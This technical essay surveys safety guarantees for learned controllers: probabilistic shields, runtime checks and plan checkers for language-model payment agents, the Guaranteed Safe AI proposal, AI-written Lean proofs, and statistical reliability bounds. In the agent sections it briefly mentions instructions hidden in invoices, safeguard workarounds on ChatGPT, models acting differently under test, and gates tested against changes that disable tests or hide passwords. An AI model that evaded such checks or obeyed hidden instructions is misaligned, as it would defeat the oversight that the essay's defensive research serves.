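A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions as a learned controller chooses them. A classical shield allows an action only if the system can still avoid every bad state with certainty afterwards. This guarantees that the system never reaches a bad state within the model. The shield also never interferes with a controller that is already perfectly safe.

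The drawback is that a classical shield blocks an action with a one-in-a-billion risk just as it blocks one that is sure to end badly. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) tests one in a small simulated corridor with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, a greedy controller that ignored safety had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. The shield cut this to zero but allowed only 2% of the controller's actions.

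A δ-shield tolerates some risk. It blocks an action only if it is too much riskier than the safest alternative. The original version compares the two risks by ratio, so when the safest action has no risk, it blocks every action that has any. Another version compares them by subtraction.

Neither version limits the total risk, because the shield checks each action separately. For example, a delivery robot might have a choice between a shortcut with a 1% chance of a crash and a safe detour. A shield that allows 1% of extra risk will approve the shortcut every time, and after 100 shortcuts the chance of at least one crash is 63%. In one of Heck and colleagues' tests, which involved managing a device's power, the limit on total risk was 1%. The δ-shield approved every action of the greedy controller, and the total risk was 47.9%.

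### Why a shield can't be both safe and fully permissive

An ideal shield would keep the total risk within the limit whatever the controller did, and would never change the actions of a controller that already met the limit. Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are systems for which no shield can do both.

In their example, a lift takes a robot to one of two corridors, each with probability 0.5. Each corridor has a safe route and a short route on which the robot always crashes. The limit on the chance of a crash is 0.5, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic simple.

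| Route in corridor 1 | Route in corridor 2 | Chance of a crash | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Short | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Short | 0.5 | Yes |
| Short | Short | 1 | No |

Suppose the robot arrives in corridor 1 and its controller chooses the short route. If the shield blocks that choice, it interferes with a controller that would have taken the safe route in corridor 2 and so was within the limit. If the shield allows the choice, it must block the short route in corridor 2, or the total could reach 1. It would then interfere with a controller that takes the short route only in corridor 2, which is also within the limit.

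The limit applies to both branches together, but the shield can observe only the one the robot is in, so more computing power would not help.

### What shields can achieve instead

Heck and colleagues offer three compromises. One is an optimistic shield, which assumes the controller would have acted as safely as possible on every branch it did not visit. The shield adds up the risk the controller takes and allows only the safest actions once the total would exceed the limit. It never interferes with a controller that meets the limit, but it doesn't guarantee that other controllers will meet it. In the lift example, it allows the short route in both corridors because each contributes a risk of only 0.5.

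A pessimistic shield assumes that the controller behaves as badly as possible elsewhere. This guarantees that the total stays within the limit, but the shield blocks the short route in both corridors. In the experiments, it allowed the same actions as the classical shield.

A saturated shield is also safe, and it is as permissive as possible within the limit. It might allow the short route in corridor 1 and forbid it in corridor 2, or the reverse. Someone has to choose between these two shields, and the theorem provides no basis for preferring either.

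To approximate a saturated shield, Heck and colleagues start with a classical one and go through a log of the controller's choices, permitting each choice only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The order of the log matters because an early choice can use up risk allowance that a more useful later choice needs. They can also build the shield while the system operates, but they must update it only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could allow the short route in whichever corridor the robot entered, and the total risk would be 1 again.

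They tested the shields on four simulated tasks, with three controllers and three risk limits for each. These are the results for the greedy controller in the corridor with the pit:

| Limit on total risk | Actions allowed by the classical shield | Actions allowed by the shield built from a log | Actual risk with the shield built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
| 10% | 2% | 20.2% | 10% |
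| 20% | 2% | 96.8% | 12.5% |

The gain depended heavily on the controller. With a controller that chose actions at random in a drone delivery task, the new shield allowed 72.2% of actions, the same share as the classical one. This is probably because a random controller seldom repeats a sequence of events, and the shield approves each sequence separately. A version that ignores the history allowed more there, 81.2% at the highest limit, but in many other cases it allowed far fewer actions.

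Computing time was not a serious obstacle. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions a second, and the largest model had 87,000 states. The more important limitation is that all these guarantees assume the engineers know every relevant probability.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

A shield can break its limit if engineers estimate the probabilities from data and treat the estimates as exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a range for each probability and builds the shield for the worst values in those ranges. For example, if an action causes no crash in 1,000 trials, a 95% interval for its crash risk runs from 0 to about 0.4%. The actual ranges have to be wider because, with the chosen confidence, all of them must contain the true probabilities at once.

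Their method needs a simulator that can try every action in every state. It also needs either a list of all possible transitions or a minimum probability for each transition. Without one of these, no amount of data can rule out an event that never appeared. Either is a strong assumption for a public road, where Koopman and Wagner expect many kinds of rare event to be missing from even 100 million miles of data.

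Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield is safe and also permits every safe policy in the model with ranges. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the controller must also divide its remaining risk among the possible outcomes before it learns which one occurs. In the lift example, it would have to assign all the remaining risk to one corridor, or split it, before the lift doors opened.

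In the experiments, the robust shields stayed within the risk limit, while shields based on single estimates often exceeded it when data were scarce. Having too few samples sometimes made it impossible to build a robust shield. Each safety measurement covered only 15 episodes, so the support for small risk limits comes mainly from the proof.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to build a shield without a simulator that can start from any state. The method requires only that engineers know which transitions are possible, and it updates the shield as the controller gains experience. The controller takes a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield would block it, because otherwise it might never discover that an unfamiliar action is safe. Some accidents are therefore expected during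 training.

The adaptive shield also doesn't account for risk already taken, and it looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. In one test, the controller chose between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, each 100 steps long. When the shield looked 75 steps ahead or fewer, 40.1% of runs with the trained controller ended in an unsafe state, compared with none when it looked 100 steps ahead. An engineer who didn't know the length of the road would have had no obvious way to choose how far ahead the shield should look.

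Recovery-based shields use a backup, as Simplex does. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy to do the task and another to stay safe. The shield allows an action only if the safe policy could take over afterwards with a small enough risk. Each step gets its own risk allowance, and the allowances add up to no more than the overall limit, which δ-shields do not ensure. For example, a 5% limit split equally over 1,000 steps allows a risk of 0.005% per step.

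The guarantee holds only if the system starts where the safe policy already meets the limit and any danger appears within a known number of steps. When the probabilities are unknown, the shield's estimates must also become accurate enough before the guarantee applies. Equal shares tend to be too cautious, but the method is simple. In four tests with known probabilities, it earned higher rewards than an earlier shield that required the controller to divide its risk among outcomes. Both shields met their limits to within experimental error.

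For machines that move continuously, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Engineers must supply a backup controller and a region that the machine never leaves under that controller. Some safety violations occurred early in training, before the predictions became reliable, but none occurred by the end.

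In one test, a simulated one-legged robot that was supposed to hop forward never fell and collected the full reward for staying upright. But the backup could guarantee safety only in a region so small that the shield intervened at every step, so the learned controller never controlled the robot.

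## Guarantees for planners and agents built on language models

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Developers turn one into an agent by connecting it to tools, such as an email account, a payment system or a command line. The model reads a request and writes a tool call, a short text that names a tool and its inputs. Ordinary software carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which writes the next call. If nobody has to approve the calls, the agent has decision authority over everything its tools can do.

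### Why the earlier proofs do not carry over

An ACAS Xu network receives five numbers and chooses among five pieces of advice, whereas an agent built on a language model can receive any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 fragments. A verifier can cover even infinitely many inputs if they form a simple region, such as every photograph within two brightness steps of a given one, but text has no such regions. Deleting "not" from "do not pay this invoice" reverses the instruction, while rewriting the whole sentence may leave its meaning unchanged.

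The set of actions is also enormous. An agent that can write a 20-character command has about 4 × 10³⁹ commands to choose from, and a harmless command can differ from a destructive one by a single character.

These agents also lack an agreed model of their environment. Engineers can model a car with equations of motion, but nobody has an equation for how a supplier will answer an email. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that an agent's behaviour can depend on its prompts, the text it retrieves, its tools, its history and the state of outside systems. A proof about the model's weights would leave out most of these. Outsiders can also steer an agent through what it reads, for example by hiding instructions in an invoice. A failure rate measured on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to how often such an attack will succeed, because the attacker chooses the input.

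Runtime assurance carries over to language models better than the other methods because it doesn't require a proof about the learned component. As with a shield, engineers can put a small program between the language model and the world and prove properties of that program.

### Two rules for a payments agent

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers. The company's handbook says to pay only approved suppliers and to spend no more than £1,000 a day. An engineer turns these sentences into a check on every payment call. The program approves a payment of x pounds to account p only if

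p ∈ A, x > 0 and S + x ≤ 1,000

where A is the list of approved accounts and S is the total already paid that day. After each approved payment, the program adds x to S.

S never exceeds £1,000, because it starts the day at zero and the program approves a payment only if the new total stays within the limit. This holds however many calls the agent makes, even if a fraudster writes all of them.

| What the agent tries | Result | Reason |
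|---|---|---|
| £400 to a stranger's account | Blocked | The account is not on the list |
| £5,000 to an approved supplier | Blocked | The total would exceed £1,000 |
| Ten payments of £150 to an approved supplier | Six go through | A seventh would bring the total to £1,050 |
| The same £300 invoice twice | Both go through | The total is only £600 |
| £900 for goods that never arrived | Goes through | Neither rule mentions deliveries |
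| No payments while a supplier waits for money | Nothing to block | There is no call to check |

An agent can meet the kind of goal in the last row by doing nothing, like the car that never leaves the garage. For example, one of Sifakis's invariant goals is a positive bank balance, which an agent can maintain by never paying anyone.

The limit does cap the damage, but only per day. If nobody notices the false invoices, the company could lose £30,000 in a month.

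Small choices in turning the handbook into code matter a lot. If the list contains suppliers' names instead of account numbers, a fraudster can supply a new account number under an approved name. If the limit applies to each payment and not to the day's total, the agent can make any number of payments just below it. The proof assumes that the program handles one payment at a time. Suppose S is £400 and two payments of £500 arrive together. If both checks read S before either payment updates it, each calculates a total of £900 and approves its payment, and the company has spent £1,400. The agent must also have no other route to the bank and no way to edit the list.

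*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes two general tools for such checks. Progent compares the name and inputs of each tool call with written rules, and MiniScope derives an agent's permissions automatically. But Zabolotnii also cites a study in which leading language models inferred the permissions a task required. They left out some that the task needed and granted others that it didn't use, so someone still has to review the permissions they write.

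### Checking the whole plan

The duplicate payment and the unpaid supplier both get past the two rules because the rules consider one call at a time. A company can instead have the language model write out its whole plan in a formal language before anything happens. A symbolic checker, which is a conventional program, then tests the plan against a formal model of the task. The model lists the relevant facts and, for each action, what must be true beforehand and what changes afterwards. For the payments agent it could be:

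- Match an invoice: requires a recorded delivery for that invoice, and marks the invoice as matched.
- Pay an invoice: requires a matched, unpaid invoice, an approved account and enough left of the daily limit. It marks the invoice as paid and adds the amount to S.

The goal is to pay every invoice due today. Suppose invoices 7 and 8 are due, for £300 and £600, and the warehouse has recorded both deliveries. The plan "match 7, pay 7, match 8, pay 8" passes and ends with S at £900. If the plan pays invoice 7 twice, the checker rejects it at the second payment because the invoice is already paid. It also rejects an empty plan because it doesn't reach the goal.

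Checking a given plan step by step against the planning model is far easier than finding a plan, so the checker can be short and fast. The language model can propose many wrong plans, as long as the system executes only a valid one.

The checker guarantees only that the plan works in the formal model. If a warehouse worker recorded a delivery that never arrived, the plan still passes and the company pays for it. If the bank rejects the first payment, the later steps may no longer be valid, so the system has to check each step again when it is due. A mistake in the goal is harder to catch. If the manager asks to pay every invoice except the disputed one, and the language model leaves out the exception when translating the request, the checker will approve a plan that pays the disputed invoice.

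This method suits invoices because a few facts describe them well, but nobody could list in advance the facts and effects involved in a request such as "settle the dispute with this supplier".

### Approvals that go out of date

Suppose a manager approves a £900 payment at 9:00, the supplier's account details change at 10:00, and the agent pays at 11:00. The transfer may pass every permission check even though the manager approved paying the old account.

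Zabolotnii proposes a "runtime assurance contract" that ties an agent's authority to current evidence. A reviewer's approval lapses if the data, rules or action change from the versions the reviewer saw. Before each important action, every mandatory condition, or gate, must return a clear yes. If a gate returns "no" or "unknown", the agent has to try again, ask a person, wait or stop. If the action needs a reviewer and no qualified one is free before the deadline, it doesn't go ahead. In 18 scripted sequences, a simpler version that kept approvals valid after such changes got five wrong.

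Some products add up risk scores instead. In an example Zabolotnii takes from one vendor's documentation, three risks have weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, and the system refuses an action if the total reaches 0.6. Even a risk that is certain contributes at most 0.45, so it can't cause a refusal on its own. For yes-or-no signals that can each occur alone, Zabolotnii proves that a score makes the same decisions as the gates exactly when the refusal threshold is no higher than the smallest weight, here 0.25, because any single risk is then enough for a refusal.

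The main test involved a coding agent that proposes changes to files. Zabolotnii wrote 87 changes with a planted fault, such as a hidden password, a disabled test or a file outside the permitted folder, and 87 similar changes without one.

| Decision rule | Faulty changes admitted | Clean changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gates, first run | 7 of 87 | 3 of 87 |
| Gates, after repair | 0 of 87 | 2 of 87 |
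| Score with the vendor's settings | 80 of 87 | 0 of 87 |
| Permission check on the declared call | 62 of 87 | 0 of 87 |

The permission check in this test was deliberately basic. It looked at the file location that the agent declared but didn't follow links, so it passed all 12 changes in which a file in a permitted folder was a link to somewhere else. A payments program that checks the supplier's name but not the account number has the same flaw.

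The zero for the repaired gates is weak evidence, because Zabolotnii had repaired them using the same cases. A language model from a different vendor than the one used to build the gates then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the gates. This time the gates admitted 35 of 79 faulty changes and refused 1 of 45 clean ones. Some of the 35 were obviously fake passwords or faults the gates were never meant to detect. Excluding those, the gates missed 16 of 62, or about a quarter. A score tuned to behave like the gates admitted the same cases, because both relied on the same detectors and neither could block a fault that no detector found.

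A second test involved merging changes into the protected version of a software project. Zabolotnii compared the contract with a separately written conventional program that enforced the same policy, including the expiry of approvals. In 24 scripted episodes with 72 attempted merges, both programs released none of the 42 merges that should have been held or blocked under the policy, and both allowed the 30 that were permitted. The contract therefore had no advantage over ordinary software with the same rules. Two sessions of one language model had determined the correct answers by reading the policy, so the result shows that both programs followed the policy but doesn't show that the policy prevents harm.

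The gates appear to stop little legitimate work in these tests, blocking about 2% of clean file changes and no permitted merges. But the cases are all invented, and nobody has measured how long real employees would wait for reviews or how much of their useful work the gates would stop.

### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose applying the same structure to AI systems far more capable than a payments agent. Their approach has three components:

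- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. It must cover every future effect that matters for safety and, where possible, err on the side of caution.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. It should express the level of risk that society tolerates, ideally after public deliberation.
- A verifier provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that the system satisfies the specification in the world model.

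For the payments agent, the formal model of invoices is a small world model, and the list and limit are the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, despite months of testing. A capable system might also recognise a test and behave differently during it. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. The comparison shows the value of a good theory, but steel and stone are much easier to model than people.

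One version of the proposal uses a gatekeeper. The AI system may run any computation, but it must deliver each solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and a simple program checks the proof before the solution can affect anything. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, gives the example of a DNA synthesis machine that makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Like the payee list, this depends on the board being right about what it approves.

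### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the model must be sound but need not be exact. She calls such a model a sound overapproximation. For example, a model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature.

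This works when a cautious system is still useful. A car that always assumes packed snow is safe on dry roads too, but it has to stay very far behind other cars. A model that allowed for anything a person might do would also be sound, but hardly any action would pass verification. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper was drafted, dismisses the idea that useful sound models are feasible. Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would write a sound model of human psychology so that a verifier could rule out manipulation, and no such model exists yet.

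Engineers could try to learn world models from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build models with measurable errors that verifiers can analyse. However, Yu's review of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe. One reason is that a planner picks the action with the best predicted result, and among thousands of candidates, that action will often be one whose result the model overestimates. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes guaranteed safety among its priorities but says that sound models of physical laws are challenging to construct.

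Hatfield-Dodds also complains that supporters point to closed, well-understood domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but to current or near-future AI's need for rigorous guarantees to argue that it is important. This criticism seems fair. Ammann claims only that the approach is worth serious investment, not that it solves all of AI risk.

Other objections are weaker. Hatfield-Dodds argues that monitoring a system in operation would be pointless with a real guarantee. But a guarantee depends on its world model, and monitoring can show that the model no longer fits, as when a road turns out to be wet. Andrew Dickson criticised supporters for promising failure rates of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

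Hatfield-Dodds called the whole agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender answered that the paper was less than a year old and that projects funded by ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, should serve as tests.

### ARIA changes course

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme has £59 million in funding. Dalrymple, its first director, set out in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, hoping this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

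In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to develop specialised AI for the purpose. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. Ammann, who has taken over as director, published a new plan in May 2026 and writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

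The programme now builds open-source tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. The first-round physical projects, including one on drug supply chains, will run to their planned end. The programme finishes at the end of 2027.

ARIA gave up the second round because of the speed of AI progress, not because a demonstration had failed, so feasibility is still disputed for physical systems. Success is easier in cybersecurity, where programming languages define what each instruction does and so give engineers a large part of the world model at the start. In an earlier US defence programme, HACMS, formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. The effort of writing the proofs has been the main obstacle to repeating this more widely.

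### What cheap proofs change

That effort is falling quickly. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Its AI model Claude wrote 13 million lines in the proof assistant Lean in 11 days. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) described a second run, in which 1,000 agents wrote a proof one-seventh as long in 28.7 hours. The researchers gave the agents the definitions, a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 lemmas from the first proof, so some of the reduction in effort came from reusing earlier work.

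Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a larger project, formalizing the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by Axiom's staff wrote 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days and had to resolve 34 noteworthy departures from the published arguments.

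Both projects started from human proofs, which a company with new software wouldn't have. This no longer looks like a decisive obstacle, since OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many with new results and some with Lean code. A company could reasonably ask for a proof that no timing of simultaneous payments can break the payments agent's daily limit. With a gatekeeper, it wouldn't matter whether a person or a machine wrote the proof.

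Someone still has to run the checker, and the checker has to be sound. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, ran out of memory trying to compile the Fermat proof and succeeded only on a machine provided by Anthropic, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean turned out in 2026 to have a soundness bug.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard worries more about whether the checked statement is the intended one. One short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, though nobody could prove it. Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Some define the sporadic groups, 26 exceptions that fit no general family, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. For about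 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code omits the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed otherwise.

Buzzard thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the classification correctly is that the agents managed to prove it. A wrong definition of one group would probably have made the theorem false. Engineers get no such warning when they leave out one of an agent's rules. If they forget to forbid paying an invoice twice, there is less to prove, and the proof succeeds.

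### Is the specification now the hard part?

Ammann expects that as machines write more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". This is already true of ordinary software around an agent. The proof for the payments program took a few sentences, but most of the harms the program let through came from things its rules didn't mention. Zabolotnii's gates failed on the new cases for a similar reason.

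It is much less true of the learned components. The best verifier in the 2026 competition left many problems about small image transformers unsettled, and language models are much larger. Ammann accepts that a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and suggests training certificates instead. Even if we could perfectly specify honest or careful behaviour, we would have no practical way to prove that a large language model meets the specification.

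Engineers avoid that proof by checking the model's actions instead of the model, but the check then depends on the accuracy of the facts it uses. For example, agents could write a proof that a company never pays an invoice without a recorded delivery. The company could still pay for goods that never arrived if someone in the warehouse recorded the delivery incorrectly.

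## Statistical guarantees from tests and operating hours

The proofs and checks described so far depend on measurements, such as how hard a car can brake or how far off its camera is when it measures a gap. Engineers can also run the whole system and count its failures. Either way, they need to know how much they can conclude from a limited number of trials. Trials of a very safe system usually produce no failures.

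### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a long clean record would take remarkable luck. With 95% confidence, we can rule out every p for which the chance of that luck is below 5%. The largest p that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

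p ≈ 3/n

A robot that completes 1,000 trials without failing has a failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The confidence level means that a robot with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests, not that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.3%. With one failure in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two, to about 6.3/n.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years. (For 99% confidence the distance is about 420 million miles. The 482 million kilometres quoted earlier from *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* is only 300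 million miles, which is closer to what 95% confidence requires.)

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles to show a rate no worse, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure that rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show a rate 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

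The 275 million miles is a minimum. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of driving that far without a death, while a car ten times safer would have a 74% chance. The mileage in the last row is much larger because telling two similar rates apart takes many deaths. The human rate also changes over time and has fallen from 1.73 in 1994.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot show that cars are safe enough before the public uses them. Larger fleets weaken this conclusion somewhat, because 2,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about seven and a half months. But a developer with that many cars on the road has, in effect, already launched. The crash rates of driverless fleets are a separate kind of evidence.

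### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's target for catastrophic failures is far harder to test. Showing a rate below one per billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying nonstop about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the ways around this. One is to extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs. In an experiment they cite, debugging one program cut its chance of failure per input from 98% to under 0.1%. But each remaining bug is rarer and takes longer to find. Butler and Finelli extended the trends for six programs to a target of one failure per billion ten-hour missions. Finding the last bug that had to be removed to reach that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending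 on the program.

Another idea is to run several separately written versions of a program and let them vote. As with backup parts in an aircraft, the reliability calculation assumes that failures are independent. Suppose two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together once in ten billion hours, but suppose they fail together once in ten million because their programmers made similar mistakes. A 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the tester might credit the system with a thousand times its real reliability. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently. Neural networks trained on similar data could easily share mistakes too.

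Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. For example, a controller that chooses a drug dose every 12 hours needs 250 million doses without a failure to show a rate below one failure per billion hours. If simulating a dose takes a tenth of a second, 300 computers could finish in a day. Cheap computing has since extended this exception. A hundred thousand processors, each simulating flight at ten times real speed, would cover 3 billion hours in about four months. However, the simulator would have to produce one-in-a-billion events at roughly the right frequency, and nobody could check that against real flights.

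Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, by asking what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose we know nothing about a system beforehand and treat all failure rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s)

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure has, on that evidence alone, only an even chance of running another 10,000 without one. High confidence that it will run for a long time without failure therefore requires strong reasons to trust it before testing begins. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that anyone had strong enough reasons to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

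The same formula does support a gradual launch. It gives 95% confidence that a further stretch about a nineteenth as long as the clean record will also be clean, so 10 million clean miles would justify roughly another half million. The formula assumes that all rates are equally plausible. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) replaces this assumption with the worst case over a set of starting beliefs.

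### Adding what engineers already know

Bayesian methods begin with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. Few assessors could justify a complete prior. With conservative Bayesian inference, they need to defend only one or two statements about the prior, and the calculation then uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with those statements.

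Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied the method to the 275-million-mile problem. They assume an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car kills people at no more than a hundredth of the human rate, and who has no view about where the other 10% of the probability lies. In the worst case, all of it lies at the human rate, the limit that the test is meant to rule out, because a more dangerous car would be easier to expose.

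That leaves two possibilities, a very safe car and a car at the limit, with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the safe one. For 95% confidence the odds must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9. After n clean miles they have grown by a factor of

e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it. Solving for n gives 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the assessor starts with only 10% confidence, the odds must grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

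The starting confidence reduces the test miles needed more than any statistical refinement could, so its source matters. Zhao and colleagues would base it mainly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that stops the car without using machine learning. Engineers can verify these by conventional methods, then ask what fraction of similar systems, verified the same way, turned out to have no safety faults after long use. Simulated driving can add to this confidence.

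This is a reasonable source for an emergency brake, but I would not extend it to the learned driver. Bensalem and colleagues point out that assessors can consider whether conventional safety software is possibly perfect, whereas failures in learned models are too easy to find for that. The brake also has to detect the obstacle, so 90% confidence in the whole car requires a perception system that justifies that confidence.

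By the same formula, a single death would raise the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, more than the roughly 435 million that the ordinary method would then require. This is because the worst case now assumes that a safe car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car isn't safe. Miles without a death also can't establish a death rate lower than the one in the assessor's original statement. For aviation's target, the method reduces 3 billion hours to about 750 million, which is still far too many to test.

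### Records that mislead

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but conditions on successive road miles are often similar. A car on a dry, empty motorway will probably still be on it a minute later. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, modelled a safety monitor whose successive results may be correlated in this way. As the clean record grew, confidence in the monitor rose at first and then fell towards zero. A very long clean run can be a sign that conditions have stayed easy, in which case it does not show how the monitor would perform in harder ones.

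The records may also lack detail. A monitor can fail by braking unnecessarily or by missing a danger, and a log that only counts failures doesn't distinguish between the two. Salako and Muhammad show that worst-case methods can give dangerously optimistic answers with such a log, because the worst case covers only the evidence that the assessor puts in. Even classifying a failure can be difficult, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

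### A margin from 99 test runs

Conformal prediction uses test runs to set a safety margin. It suits the earlier problem of a camera that overstates the gap to an obstacle, because it can supply the margin that the car must subtract for its barrier proof to hold. To find a margin with an error rate of 5%, engineers can do the following:

1. Choose one number to describe the error in a run, here the largest overstatement of the gap during one approach to an obstacle.
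2. Record it for 99 approaches that played no part in training the network.
3. Sort the 99 errors from smallest to largest.
4. Use the 95th smallest as the margin. If it is 3 metres, the car subtracts 3 metres from every gap it measures.

The next approach will add a 100th error to the 99 already recorded. If all 100 come from the same conditions, the new error is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 (smallest) to 100. It has a 95% chance of ranking 95th or lower, in which case it is no larger than the margin. With n runs and an error rate of α, the engineers would set the margin to the error whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. They need no model of the network or of how its errors are distributed.

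The 95% is an average over possible sets of 99 calibration runs and over new runs. A particular set may contain too many easy approaches. If the runs are independent, the true rate of errors beyond the margin will exceed 5% in about 44% of sets and 9% in about one set in 20. Engineers who want more assurance about their own set could set the margin at the 98th smallest error, which gives 96% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%.

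The guarantee is also an average over conditions. If the margin fails in 2.5% of approaches by day and 15% at night, and a fifth of approaches happen at night, the overall failure rate is 5%. People who ride at night therefore get a much weaker guarantee than the overall rate suggests.

The argument about ranks requires exchangeable data, meaning that every order of the 100 runs is equally likely. Successive camera frames are not exchangeable because they resemble their neighbours, so the example uses one number per approach. Runs from July would also be a poor guide to runs in January.

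Conformal prediction is still limited by the number of test runs. Guaranteeing an error rate of one in 1,000 takes at least 999 runs, and one in a billion takes almost a billion. The 5% in the example is the chance that the proof's assumption fails. The chance of a crash should be much lower, but a taxi that approaches 200 obstacles a day would exceed its margin about ten times a day.

### Planning with the margin

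Robots often follow plans made with a simplified model of how they move. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses conformal prediction to bound the difference between the model and the real system. The planner works with tighter limits, for example by treating obstacles as larger than they are. Any plan that meets the tighter limits in the model will meet the original ones on the real system with a chosen probability. In tests, robots completed substantially more tasks with these plans than with plans based on the model alone.

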